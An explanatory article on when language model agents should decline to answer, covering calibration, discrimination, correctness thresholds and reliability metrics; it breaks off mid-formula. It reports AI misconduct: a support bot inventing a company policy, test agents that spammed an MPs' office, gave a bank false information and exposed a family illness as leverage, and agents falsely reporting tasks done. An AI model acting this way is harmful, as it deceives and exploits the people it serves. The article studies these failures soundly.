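# Knowing when not to answer: abstention, calibration and the reliability of language model agents

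## What does it mean for an agent to know when not to answer?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as searching, calling other software (its tools), changing records and writing to people. Abstention means declining to answer or act because the system doesn't know the answer or can't do the task. Research on abstention covers when a system should decline and to what extent current systems do.

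A passenger tells an airline's customer-service agent that they have just flown home from a funeral, and asks how many days they have left to claim the bereavement refund. The airline does not give this refund after a trip is over. The agent can name a deadline anyway, such as ninety days. It can also say that it does not know of any such refund, ask where the passenger read about it, or pass the case to a member of staff.

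*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a wrong answer from the chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, that people who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The same reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on flights, applied within the week, and was still arguing with the airline by email the following February. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada never disclosed what sort of program the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

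A later case involved an AI support bot at Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant. A customer complained that the software logged them out whenever they switched machines. The bot replied that Cursor was built for "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*), but no such policy existed. The customer had no way to tell, because a made-up policy that arrives through a company's own support channel looks just like a real one, as PYMNTS points out in *Courts to Companies*.

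From 1 January 2027, the law will require businesses in California to try to connect a customer caught in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). But a handoff is only sometimes the best reply, depending on why the agent isn't answering.

### Sorting the cases

The passenger's question rests on the false premise that a refund exists, so no number of days is correct. It is an unanswerable query, a question with no correct answer whoever receives it. If the agent already has the airline's rules, the best reply is to correct the premise. Otherwise, it should say that it doesn't have the rules and look them up or pass the question on.

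Other questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives an algebra problem in which *x* is a positive number satisfying cos(arctan(*x*)) = *x*, and the task is to find *x*² + *y*. A system that is good at algebra will find that *x*² is about 0.618, but the problem doesn't say what *y* is. Liang and colleagues distinguish such questions from vague ones. The meaning of this problem is clear but information is missing, whereas a passenger who writes "Can I change it?" may have all the information but hasn't said what "it" is. Asking back takes little effort in both cases, but the agent should ask for the missing information in the first and for the intended meaning in the second.

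There are also questions whose answers nobody can know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" Neither a follow-up question nor a handoff will help an agent answer it.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for abstention, sorts questions more finely, into six scenarios. Besides false premises and unknown answers, it separates missing context from unclear intent, as Liang and colleagues do, and adds stale questions (about events after the model's training) and subjective ones. It describes the six as overlapping and incomplete, which seems right. The subjective questions differ from the others. Someone who asks whether Lisbon or Porto is nicer for a weekend gets much more from a reply that compares the two and leaves the choice open than from "I don't know".

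Stale questions belong to a different category, questions that have an answer which the particular system lacks. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes what is unknown to all humans from what is unknown to one model. Obscure facts are the standard example of the second. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a preprint, tested models on a bank of such facts in several languages, and each model lacked between 67 and 93 per cent of the bank in each language. Of the facts missing from at least one of two models, between 75 and 91 per cent were missing from both. So a second model is often a poor place to send a question that the first cannot answer, and a search engine or a person may do better.

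A model also does not always clearly have or lack an answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* distinguishes a class of facts that a model gets right when the question is phrased one way and wrong when it is phrased another.

People give agents tasks as well as questions, and some of these tasks are infeasible, meaning that the agent cannot complete them with the tools and permissions it has. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to process a payment without a payment tool. Related tools may still work, so the agent can spend a long time looking up the customer and checking the balance without getting any closer to making the payment. The request is sensible, and a colleague with the right access could complete it quickly.

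Sometimes an agent is given a task that nobody could complete. The testing company Vals AI asked six personal-assistant models to recover a £350 train refund after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 spammed an MPs' office 50 times, Gemini gave a bank false information, and one assistant disclosed an illness in the family to five companies as leverage. An agent that fails to decline may take actions the user cannot undo, such as sending these emails, whereas a chatbot only gives a false answer.

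### Hallucination, confidence, calibration, discrimination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, such as Cursor's device policy. Some writers use the word for any false output and call the gap-filling kind "confabulation", but writers more commonly use "hallucination" for both.

"Confidence" in that definition means the tone of the reply. Researchers also use the word for a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. They can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The tone may not match the number, so a reply can sound certain even when the model assigned its words low probabilities.

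Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose the airline's agent answers 100 questions and attaches "80 per cent" to each answer. If 80 of the answers are right, the agent is perfectly calibrated. But a manager who wants to hold back the 20 wrong answers can't use the stated confidence to identify them, because it is the same for all 100.

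The manager needs discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A second agent might attach 95 per cent confidence to each of its right answers and 90 per cent to each of its wrong ones. Its calibration is terrible, because answers marked 90 per cent are never right. But a manager who had noticed the pattern could catch every error by rejecting answers marked below 92 per cent.

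### From reading tests to "self-knowledge"

Modern work on unanswerable questions owes a lot to the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading test in which a program receives a paragraph and a question and has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. In the first version, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a program could do well by finding the phrase that looked most like an answer, without checking whether the text supported it.

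Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, closed that route with SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions whose answers are not in the accompanying paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote each question to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, but a careless reader could answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

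About half of the wrong answers that programs and people gave to these questions exactly matched the tempting phrase. The best program scored 66.3 and humans scored 89.5 on a scale that measures how far an answer's words overlap with the correct ones and gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question. The same design had scored 85.8 on the old version of the dataset. The carefully written questions were also harder than ones made unanswerable by a simple rule that swapped a word or a number, since the best program reached 89.6 on sets containing those. The labels are good but imperfect, as Rajpurkar and colleagues found when they checked 100 questions labelled unanswerable by hand and 7 could be answered.

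But the 1937 treaty did have a name, so the question is unanswerable only for a reader confined to that one paragraph. Yin and colleagues objected to SQuAD 2.0 on this ground and wanted questions that no extra paragraph could answer. They collected 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora, had three analysts with access to search engines judge each one independently, and kept the 1,032 that all three called unanswerable. They then added 2,337 questions on similar topics that can be answered from Wikipedia. They named the dataset SelfAware and the skill it tests "self-knowledge".

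A program compares the model's reply with a list of sentences that express uncertainty, and counts the reply as uncertain if any part of it is similar enough. The final score, also called F1 but unrelated to word overlap, is higher when a model expresses uncertainty on more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the others. GPT-4, the best of the 20 models in the study, scored 75.47 per cent on a sample of 100 questions. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93 per cent. The terms "self-aware" and "self-knowledge" refer here to a measurable pattern of expressing doubt in replies, not to consciousness.

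Even as a measure of behaviour, SelfAware captures less than "knowing what you don't know". It tests whether a model can recognise that a question has no answer, which is a different skill from recognising that its own answer is wrong. GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64 per cent of the answerable questions. On the rest, "I'm not sure" would have been accurate, but the scoring would have marked it as a mistake.

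Some of the labels are also debatable. In one question, John earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding and spends "3 or 5" dollars a week, and the task is to work out how long the money will last. The answer seems to be eight weeks or just under five, and a reply that gave both figures would satisfy most people. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27 were matters of personal taste, such as whether one would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea, and a model's answer to these would be a bit silly at worst.

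### Abstention and safety refusal

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts this work by three reasons to decline. The query may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond anyone's knowledge. The model may have too little confidence in its answer. Or the question or answer may conflict with human values, for example by compromising somebody's safety or privacy. In their scheme, a system should decline outright if it fails completely on any one of these three counts.

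Wen and colleagues count all of this as abstention. That makes sense for someone designing a chatbot, since "I can't help with that" looks the same to the user whatever the reason. But the third reason, that the request is harmful, is better left out when the question is whether a system can tell what it does not know. If a stranger asks the airline's agent for another passenger's home address, the agent should decline even if it has the address on file and full access to it. This is a safety refusal, and no extra knowledge or better tool would change the reply. When an agent abstains, it declines only because it lacks a fact or a tool, and it should go ahead once it has what was missing.

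Mixing the two also makes the measurements harder to interpret. The survey lists a metric for how often a model fails to abstain when it should, which is the basis for the success rate of attacks on the model's safety rules. On a mixed test set, guessing at the fastest transport of 2050 would raise this rate just as giving out a home address would.

Abstention can be full, where the system gives no answer, or partial, where it combines abstaining with answering. The survey's example of partial abstention is a reply that begins "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be". Wen and colleagues exclude replies that ignore the question or quietly swap it for an easier one, which they class as failures to follow instructions. Under that exclusion, an agent that issues a voucher because it cannot issue a refund, then reports the job as done, has not abstained even partially.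 If it instead prepares the refund form, stops there and explains that a person must approve the payment, it has partially abstained and still done something useful.

A full abstention can be useful too, if it comes with a reason. After a bare "I don't know", the user has to work out what went wrong. If a model declines the algebra problem, Liang and colleagues want it to add that *y* has not been defined, so that the user can define it.

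*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ability to abstain as withholding a response when uncertain or when there is no definite answer, without hurting performance. Declining is therefore not good in itself. Over-abstention, which means declining what the system could have answered or done correctly, is the easiest way to break the performance condition, and a poorly designed test may barely penalize it. On SQuAD 2.0, a program that declined every question would have scored 48.9, only about 17 points below the best real system of 2018.

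## Why is declining counted as part of reliability?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give this as the classical definition. An agent that replies "I don't know" has not performed the function of answering, so at first sight declining is just another way to fail. The argument for counting it as part of reliability goes like this:

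1. Some of the queries that an agent receives will always be unanswerable.
2. A wrong answer that looks right costs more than an open "I don't know".
3. The person or program that receives an answer cannot tell a wrong one from a right one.
4. So, of two systems with the same accuracy, the one that marks its limits is more dependable.

### Do the premises hold?

Accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), because some real-world questions cannot be answered. The information may be unavailable, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may be too small to work out the answer. A search tool or a larger model can often supply a missing fact, but neither can supply one that does not exist, such as the deadline for a refund that was never offered.

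Even so, whether "never" holds depends on how answers are graded. If a grader accepts "there is no such refund" as the right answer, a model could in principle get every question right, in some cases by abstaining. Declining is then part of being accurate on unanswerable queries.

Counting declining as part of reliability helps answer the objection, discussed by Rabanser and colleagues, that reliability will follow automatically as models improve. A model that succeeds at everything is consistent, and full confidence in its answers is always justified. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from succeeding at every realistic task and that researchers keep writing harder tests. That reply weakens as models improve. But even an excellent model will need to decline some requests, because passengers will still ask about refunds that don't exist, and the model will have no deadline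 to give them.

A wrong answer usually does more harm than an admission of ignorance, though how much more varies enormously. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt phoned the airline on the same day as using its chatbot, and a representative said the bereavement fare was roughly C$380 each way. If the chatbot had said it didn't know whether travellers could claim the fare after their trip, Moffatt might have settled the matter by asking the airline's staff one more question. The Civil Resolution Tribunal valued the loss from the wrong answer at C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges.

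Other wrong answers do almost no harm. A programmer who asks for a line of code, runs it and sees it fail has lost a few seconds, so a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of working is better than none.

Unlike Moffatt, the programmer can also tell that the answer is wrong. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another, and that Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. A program that receives the answer is often in a worse position than Moffatt. If it expects a number of days and receives "90", it will copy that into the customer's record.

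Rabanser and colleagues use the same case to argue for measuring confidence, saying that calibration tests would have revealed that the chatbot's confidence did not match its accuracy. The case is weak support for this argument because the chatbot may have recited scripted replies, in which case it had no confidence estimate to test. A poor calibration score would also have shown only a general problem with the chatbot, without identifying the reply about refunds. Their other observation, that the chatbot had no way to defer to an authoritative source on policy questions, seems to fit the case better.

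OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The two models have almost the same accuracy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Overall, o4-mini is slightly more accurate. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini gives an answer, it is right 46 per cent of the time (22 out of 48), against 24 per cent for o4-mini. Its answers are therefore about twice as likely to be right, although more than half of them are still wrong. The models differ in more than their willingness to decline, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of declining.

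### How sure is sure enough?

Whether an agent should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining costs *d* points. If the agent has probability *p* of being right, then answering is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and declining is worth −*d*. Answering is better when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*d*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L* − *d*, and so

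*p* > (*L* − *d*) / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, the probability of being right above which answering is worth more than declining.

Suppose a right refund deadline does 1 point of good and a wrong one does 9 points of harm, so *L* = 9. If declining does no harm, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If declining does 1 point of harm, perhaps because the passenger then has to phone and wait in a queue, the threshold is 8/10, or 0.8. An agent that is 85 per cent sure should therefore decline in the first case and answer in the second.

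A good handoff raises the threshold. Suppose the airline's staff always give the right answer and the passenger loses half a point by waiting. Declining then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so *d* is −0.5 and the threshold is 0.95. The agent should hand over anything it is less than 95 per cent sure of, as long as the staff can keep up.

Checking an agent's answers lowers the confidence threshold for giving them. Suppose that an employee reads the agent's drafts and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If a wrong draft loses 1 point when caught and 9 when missed, the average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. With *d* = 1, the threshold drops to 1.6/3.6, or about 0.44. So at 50 per cent confidence, the same agent should offer an answer to the employee but withhold it from the passenger.

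Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability as a whole matters more when nobody checks an agent's work. They think coding assistants have become popular despite their mistakes because a person reviews what they produce before it takes effect, whereas nobody reviews a customer-service chatbot's replies before the customer sees them. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but fails unpredictably might do well as an assistant and still be unfit to work alone. They suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for an agent to reach before it moves from a trial to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification.

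The threshold rule also works only if *p* is accurate. With *L* = 9, an agent that is 95 per cent sure of its answers would gain an average of half a point from each if that confidence were correct. If it is right only 55 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 3.5 points on each.

Which of the two models does better on SimpleQA depends on the penalties for a wrong answer (*L*) and for declining (*d*). Over 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*L* − 52*d* and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*L* − *d*. If declining has no penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever *L* exceeds 2/49, about a twenty-fifth of the point earned for a right answer. If declining loses 1 point, *L* has to exceed 53/49, or about 1.08. The more cautious model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is the better choice over a wide range of penalties, but not for someone who considers "I don't know" as bad as a wrong answer.

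### Is the most reliable agent one that always declines?

Reliability has to mean more than avoiding errors, because an agent that declines every request never gives a wrong answer. If avoiding errors were enough, an airline agent that told every passenger it didn't know would be perfectly reliable.

The penalty for declining addresses this. Suppose an agent would answer 950 of 1,000 queries correctly and 50 wrongly, with *L* = 9 and *d* = 1. It scores 950 − 450 = 500 if it answers them all and −1,000 if it declines them all. An ideal agent would decline only the 50 it would get wrong and score 950 − 50 = 900.

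Real agents will also decline some queries that they would have got right. Each error avoided saves 8 points, because the agent loses 1 point instead of 9. Each unnecessary "I don't know" wastes 2 points, because the agent loses 1 point instead of gaining 1. An agent that avoids all 50 errors can therefore make 200 unnecessary abstentions before it would do better to answer everything. That is 21 per cent of the queries it would have got right. The limit is this high only because the penalty for errors is so large here and the agent catches every one.

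Declining every question is sometimes the better policy. Under the same scoring, an agent that declined all 100 questions in a SimpleQA-like test would lose 100 points. Based on their published results, gpt-5-thinking-mini would lose 264 and o4-mini would lose 652. If a wrong answer does this much damage, neither model should answer such questions on its own.

More generally, declining a question the agent would have answered correctly loses 1 + *d* points, and answering wrongly instead of declining loses *L* − *d*. Over-abstention is therefore the worse fault when *L* is less than 1 + 2*d*, which is also exactly when the correctness threshold is below one half.

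An airline might cancel a flight at midnight, when no staff are on duty and the last seat on the morning flight will go within minutes. A wrong rebooking still scores −9, but declining might score −6, since the passenger will probably be stranded. The threshold is then 3/10, so the agent should take the seat even if it is only 40 per cent sure that the passenger would want this flight.

*How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends mixing answerable and unanswerable questions in tests of abstention, so that developers can see whether a model declines the unanswerable ones and still answers the rest. A test can also use an open rubric, which tells the model, as part of the question, how right answers, errors and abstentions are scored.

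### What changes over twenty steps?

A chatbot can make one mistake per question, but an agent that rebooks a family's holiday may take twenty steps and can go wrong at any of them. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and one error spoils the result. The probability of an error-free run is then 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so the agent fails on about a third of its tasks even though it gets 98 per cent of its steps right.

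Suppose next that the agent never notices its errors. Then all of the failed runs, 33 per cent of the total, are silent failures. In such a run, the agent reports that it has rebooked the holiday when it has not, and the family finds out at the airport.

Now suppose the agent notices half of all errors and halts as soon as it notices one. At the first error in a failed run, it halts half the time and otherwise carries on with the error in place. Silent failures therefore fall from 33 per cent of runs to about 17 per cent, and the remaining failures become halts. The success rate stays at 67 per cent because halting does not repair errors.

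Counting by the first error makes a small difference. In 1 to 2 per cent of all runs, the agent misses one error, then notices a later one and halts. By then, the first error may already have caused damage.

The example optimistically assumes that the agent never halts without a reason. If it also stopped unnecessarily at one in every hundred correct steps, only 55 per cent of runs would succeed, because over-abstention compounds over many steps just as errors do. Halting can also cause harm, for instance if the agent has cancelled the old flights but not yet booked the new ones.

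Halting a run increases successes only if somebody takes over. If staff completed every run that the agent halted after noticing its first error, about 83 per cent of the families would get their holiday.

Some engineers would credit the agent with that 83 per cent even if nobody took over. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system behaves successfully and reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or hands over to a person. An agent that halts mid-booking has done better than one that invents a confirmation number. But the family still has no booking, and customers would complain if a travel company advertised the agent as "83 per cent reliable".

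Pan and colleagues also hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. On that view, the agent is 67 per cent reliable if its intended function is to make bookings, and 83 per cent reliable if its function also includes handing over the bookings it can't make. Both figures can be right, so a buyer should ask which one they are being given.

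### Predictability as a measured part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how safety-critical fields such as aviation, nuclear power and the car industry judge reliability, and found four concerns that recur under different names. One is consistency, or whether a system behaves the same way each time. Another is robustness, or whether it keeps working when conditions change, for example when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently. A third is safety, which they define narrowly as whether the harm stays limited when something goes wrong.

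Declining falls under predictability, which is whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Engineers in these fields often build in a "safe mode" that does less, but safely, when uncertainty gets too high. An agent that hands over the cases it is unsure about is doing something similar.

The study turned these concerns into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 tasks from the airline part of τ-bench ("tau-bench"), in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. The airline part has 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 in which other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys.

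Each agent attempted every task five times. After it finished, Rabanser and colleagues prompted it to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, with the full record of its actions in view. They chose self-rating because companies that use leading models through ordinary interfaces can't see the models' internal probabilities, and using a second model as a judge adds delay and expense.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well on both sets of tasks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. This is disappointing for a manager who wants to know which answers to hold back. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on the harder GAIA tasks.

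Faulty tests can make agents look more overconfident than they are. If an agent confidently solves a task but the answer key is wrong, the test records a confident error. Rabanser and colleagues found that almost every agent scored better on predictability on the 26 checked airline tasks than on the full set of 50.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency was particularly weak. An agent that succeeds in a fraction *q* of its runs on a task gets a consistency score of (2*q* − 1)², so three successes out of five earn only 0.04 out of 1. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the average because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The newest leading models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds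 were the most common violation across all models.

An agent that always declines can get perfect scores on these metrics too. It fails every task, so *q* is 0 and the formula gives it a 1 for consistency. If it rates its confidence at 0 every time, its predictability is also perfect. This is possible because Rabanser and colleagues wanted metrics that do not depend on accuracy. Anyone choosing an agent by these scores should look at its accuracy as well.

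The study asked agents to rate their work after finishing, which is slightly different from declining. By then, a τ-bench agent might already have refunded the wrong customer, and the agents did not have to act on their ratings. Accurate ratings would help a company decide which finished cases to check while it can still reverse them. Tests with infeasible tasks can measure whether an agent stops in time, and other studies have asked agents to predict their success before they start.

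Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. Their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each set used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. A different scaffold might change the results. Where they could, they turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. A language model judged safety, and the choice of metrics is partly subjective.

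They also do not claim to have measured reliability in the classical sense. That would require an agreed definition of failure, a known range of requests, and fixed operating conditions, none of which agents have yet.

### What developers ask of unsure models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. In 2025 OpenAI summarised the relevant rule as preferring to express uncertainty or ask for clarification over giving confident information that may be wrong. The company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes doing work that people can rely on.

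According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new version also says that a model should cover all the readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. Mowshowitz contrasts this rule-based approach with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue.

A model can be truthful about its uncertainty without declining to answer. It can name a refund deadline and add that it is only 60 per cent sure, which is useful to somebody reading the chat. But if a program then copies the deadline into a letter and leaves out the caveat, the customer is no better off than Moffatt was. The business that deploys the agent still has to decide how sure the agent must be before it answers, because only the business knows what errors cost and whether anybody is available to take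 over when the agent declines.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several models against the previous version of the spec, using 596 short conversations and GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. The share of replies graded compliant was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, including tone and formatting, and don't measure the handling of uncertainty separately. The conversations were also simple and everyday, with no agent tasks, so a model could do well on them and still, as an agent, issue a refund that it should have queried.

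## What does calibration measure, and when does it tell a model to decline?

The correctness threshold sets how sure an agent must be before it answers. To apply it, a business needs the agent's probability of being right on each query. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the business has to rely on a confidence score, which may be badly wrong. Checking these scores takes little extra work. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that the standard calibration measures need only a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether it was right, and that most benchmarks already supply both.

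### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. A assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer. B assigns 90 per cent confidence to 60 of its answers, and 54 of those are right. It assigns 40 per cent confidence to the other 40, and 16 of those are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

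ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7. B's answers fall into two bins, and confidence equals accuracy in each, so both models have an ECE of zero.

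ECE doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Any model can get an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as A does. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose one bin holds 50 answers marked 81 per cent, all of them right, and 50 marked 99 per cent, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90 per cent, so the underconfidence in the first group cancels out the overconfidence in the second.

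The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

BS = (1 / *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the same sum for B gives 0.15.

A model cannot improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If it has probability *p* of being right and reports *c*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². The slope of this with respect to *c* is 2(*c* − *p*), so the penalty is lowest when *c* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Without the squares, the score would not be proper. A model with a 70 per cent chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70 per cent, but only 0.3 if it reported 100 per cent.

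If we group the answers by confidence, the Brier score splits into two parts:

BS = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(confₖ − accₖ)² + Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) accₖ(1 − accₖ)

The first sum penalises miscalibration. The second is small when each group is almost all right or almost all wrong. The first sum is zero for both A and B, so B's whole advantage comes from better separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The Brier score doesn't show which of its two parts is at fault, and it also depends on how hard the questions are. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that small models could get good Brier scores on a programming test because nearly all of their programs were wrong, which made the results easy to predict.

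AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ Pr(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

where *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the confidence scores of the right and the wrong answer. A's answers always tie, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, and 708 are ties, so its AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

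AUROC uses only the order of the confidence numbers, so it doesn't measure whether they match how often the model is right. It also ignores accuracy, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that it can mislead when people compare different models. A model that gets 99 of the 100 questions right, but whose confidence doesn't help identify the one it missed, scores only 0.5, though most people would still prefer it to B.

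Suppose a model C gives the same answers as B but is overconfident. It assigns 99 per cent confidence where B assigns 90, and 85 per cent where B assigns 40. Suppose also that the business has set the threshold at 80 per cent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Questions answered at a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
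| Errors among those answers | 0 | 6 | 30 |

A declines every question, which is right given how little its confidence distinguishes one answer from another, but not useful. C answers everything and makes 30 errors, although it ranks its answers as well as B does. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and declining loses 1, which is one way to arrive at a threshold of 0.8, A scores −100, B −40 and C −200. Calibration makes a threshold meaningful, but for the threshold to be useful, the model's confidence must also discriminate between right and wrong answers.

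A manager could repair C by raising its threshold to 0.9, which would make it behave just like B, but no comparable change would repair A. Before raising C's threshold, the manager would have to check enough of its answers to learn that those it gives with 85 per cent confidence are right 40 per cent of the time.

### From confidence to declining

The rule that links confidence to declining is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rejection rule for pattern recognition systems, which may pass over an input when they are unsure how to classify it. Suppose an error costs 1, declining costs *c* and a right answer costs nothing. The correctness threshold is then 1 − *c*, so a system with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

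*p* > 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the system doesn't need an exact estimate of *p*. With *c* = 0.2, it only has to determine whether *p* is above 0.8, so its decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. Similarly, if an airline knew that its agent was more overconfident about refunds than about baggage, it could set a higher confidence threshold for refund questions.

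El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the trade-off between answering more and erring less its modern form. In their scheme, a system has two parts. One part, *f*, produces an answer to each input *x*. The other, *g*, decides whether to give it, with *g*(*x*) = 1 for answering and 0 for declining. Selective prediction is the general name for this arrangement, and two quantities describe how well it works:

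coverage = E[*g*(*X*)]

selective risk = E[loss × *g*(*X*)] / coverage

E means the average over all inputs, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. So coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. Neither measure alone shows both how many queries the system declined and whether it declined the right ones. At a threshold of 0.8, B has 60 per cent coverage and 10 per cent selective risk.

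The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. B's risk stays at about 10 per cent until coverage reaches 60 per cent. It then climbs to 22.5 per cent at 80 per cent coverage and to 30 per cent when B answers everything. A can only decline at random, so its risk is about 30 per cent at every level of coverage.

The area under this curve (AURC) reduces it to one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for a set of *N* answers as

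AURC = (1 / *N*) Σ *R*₍ᵢ₎

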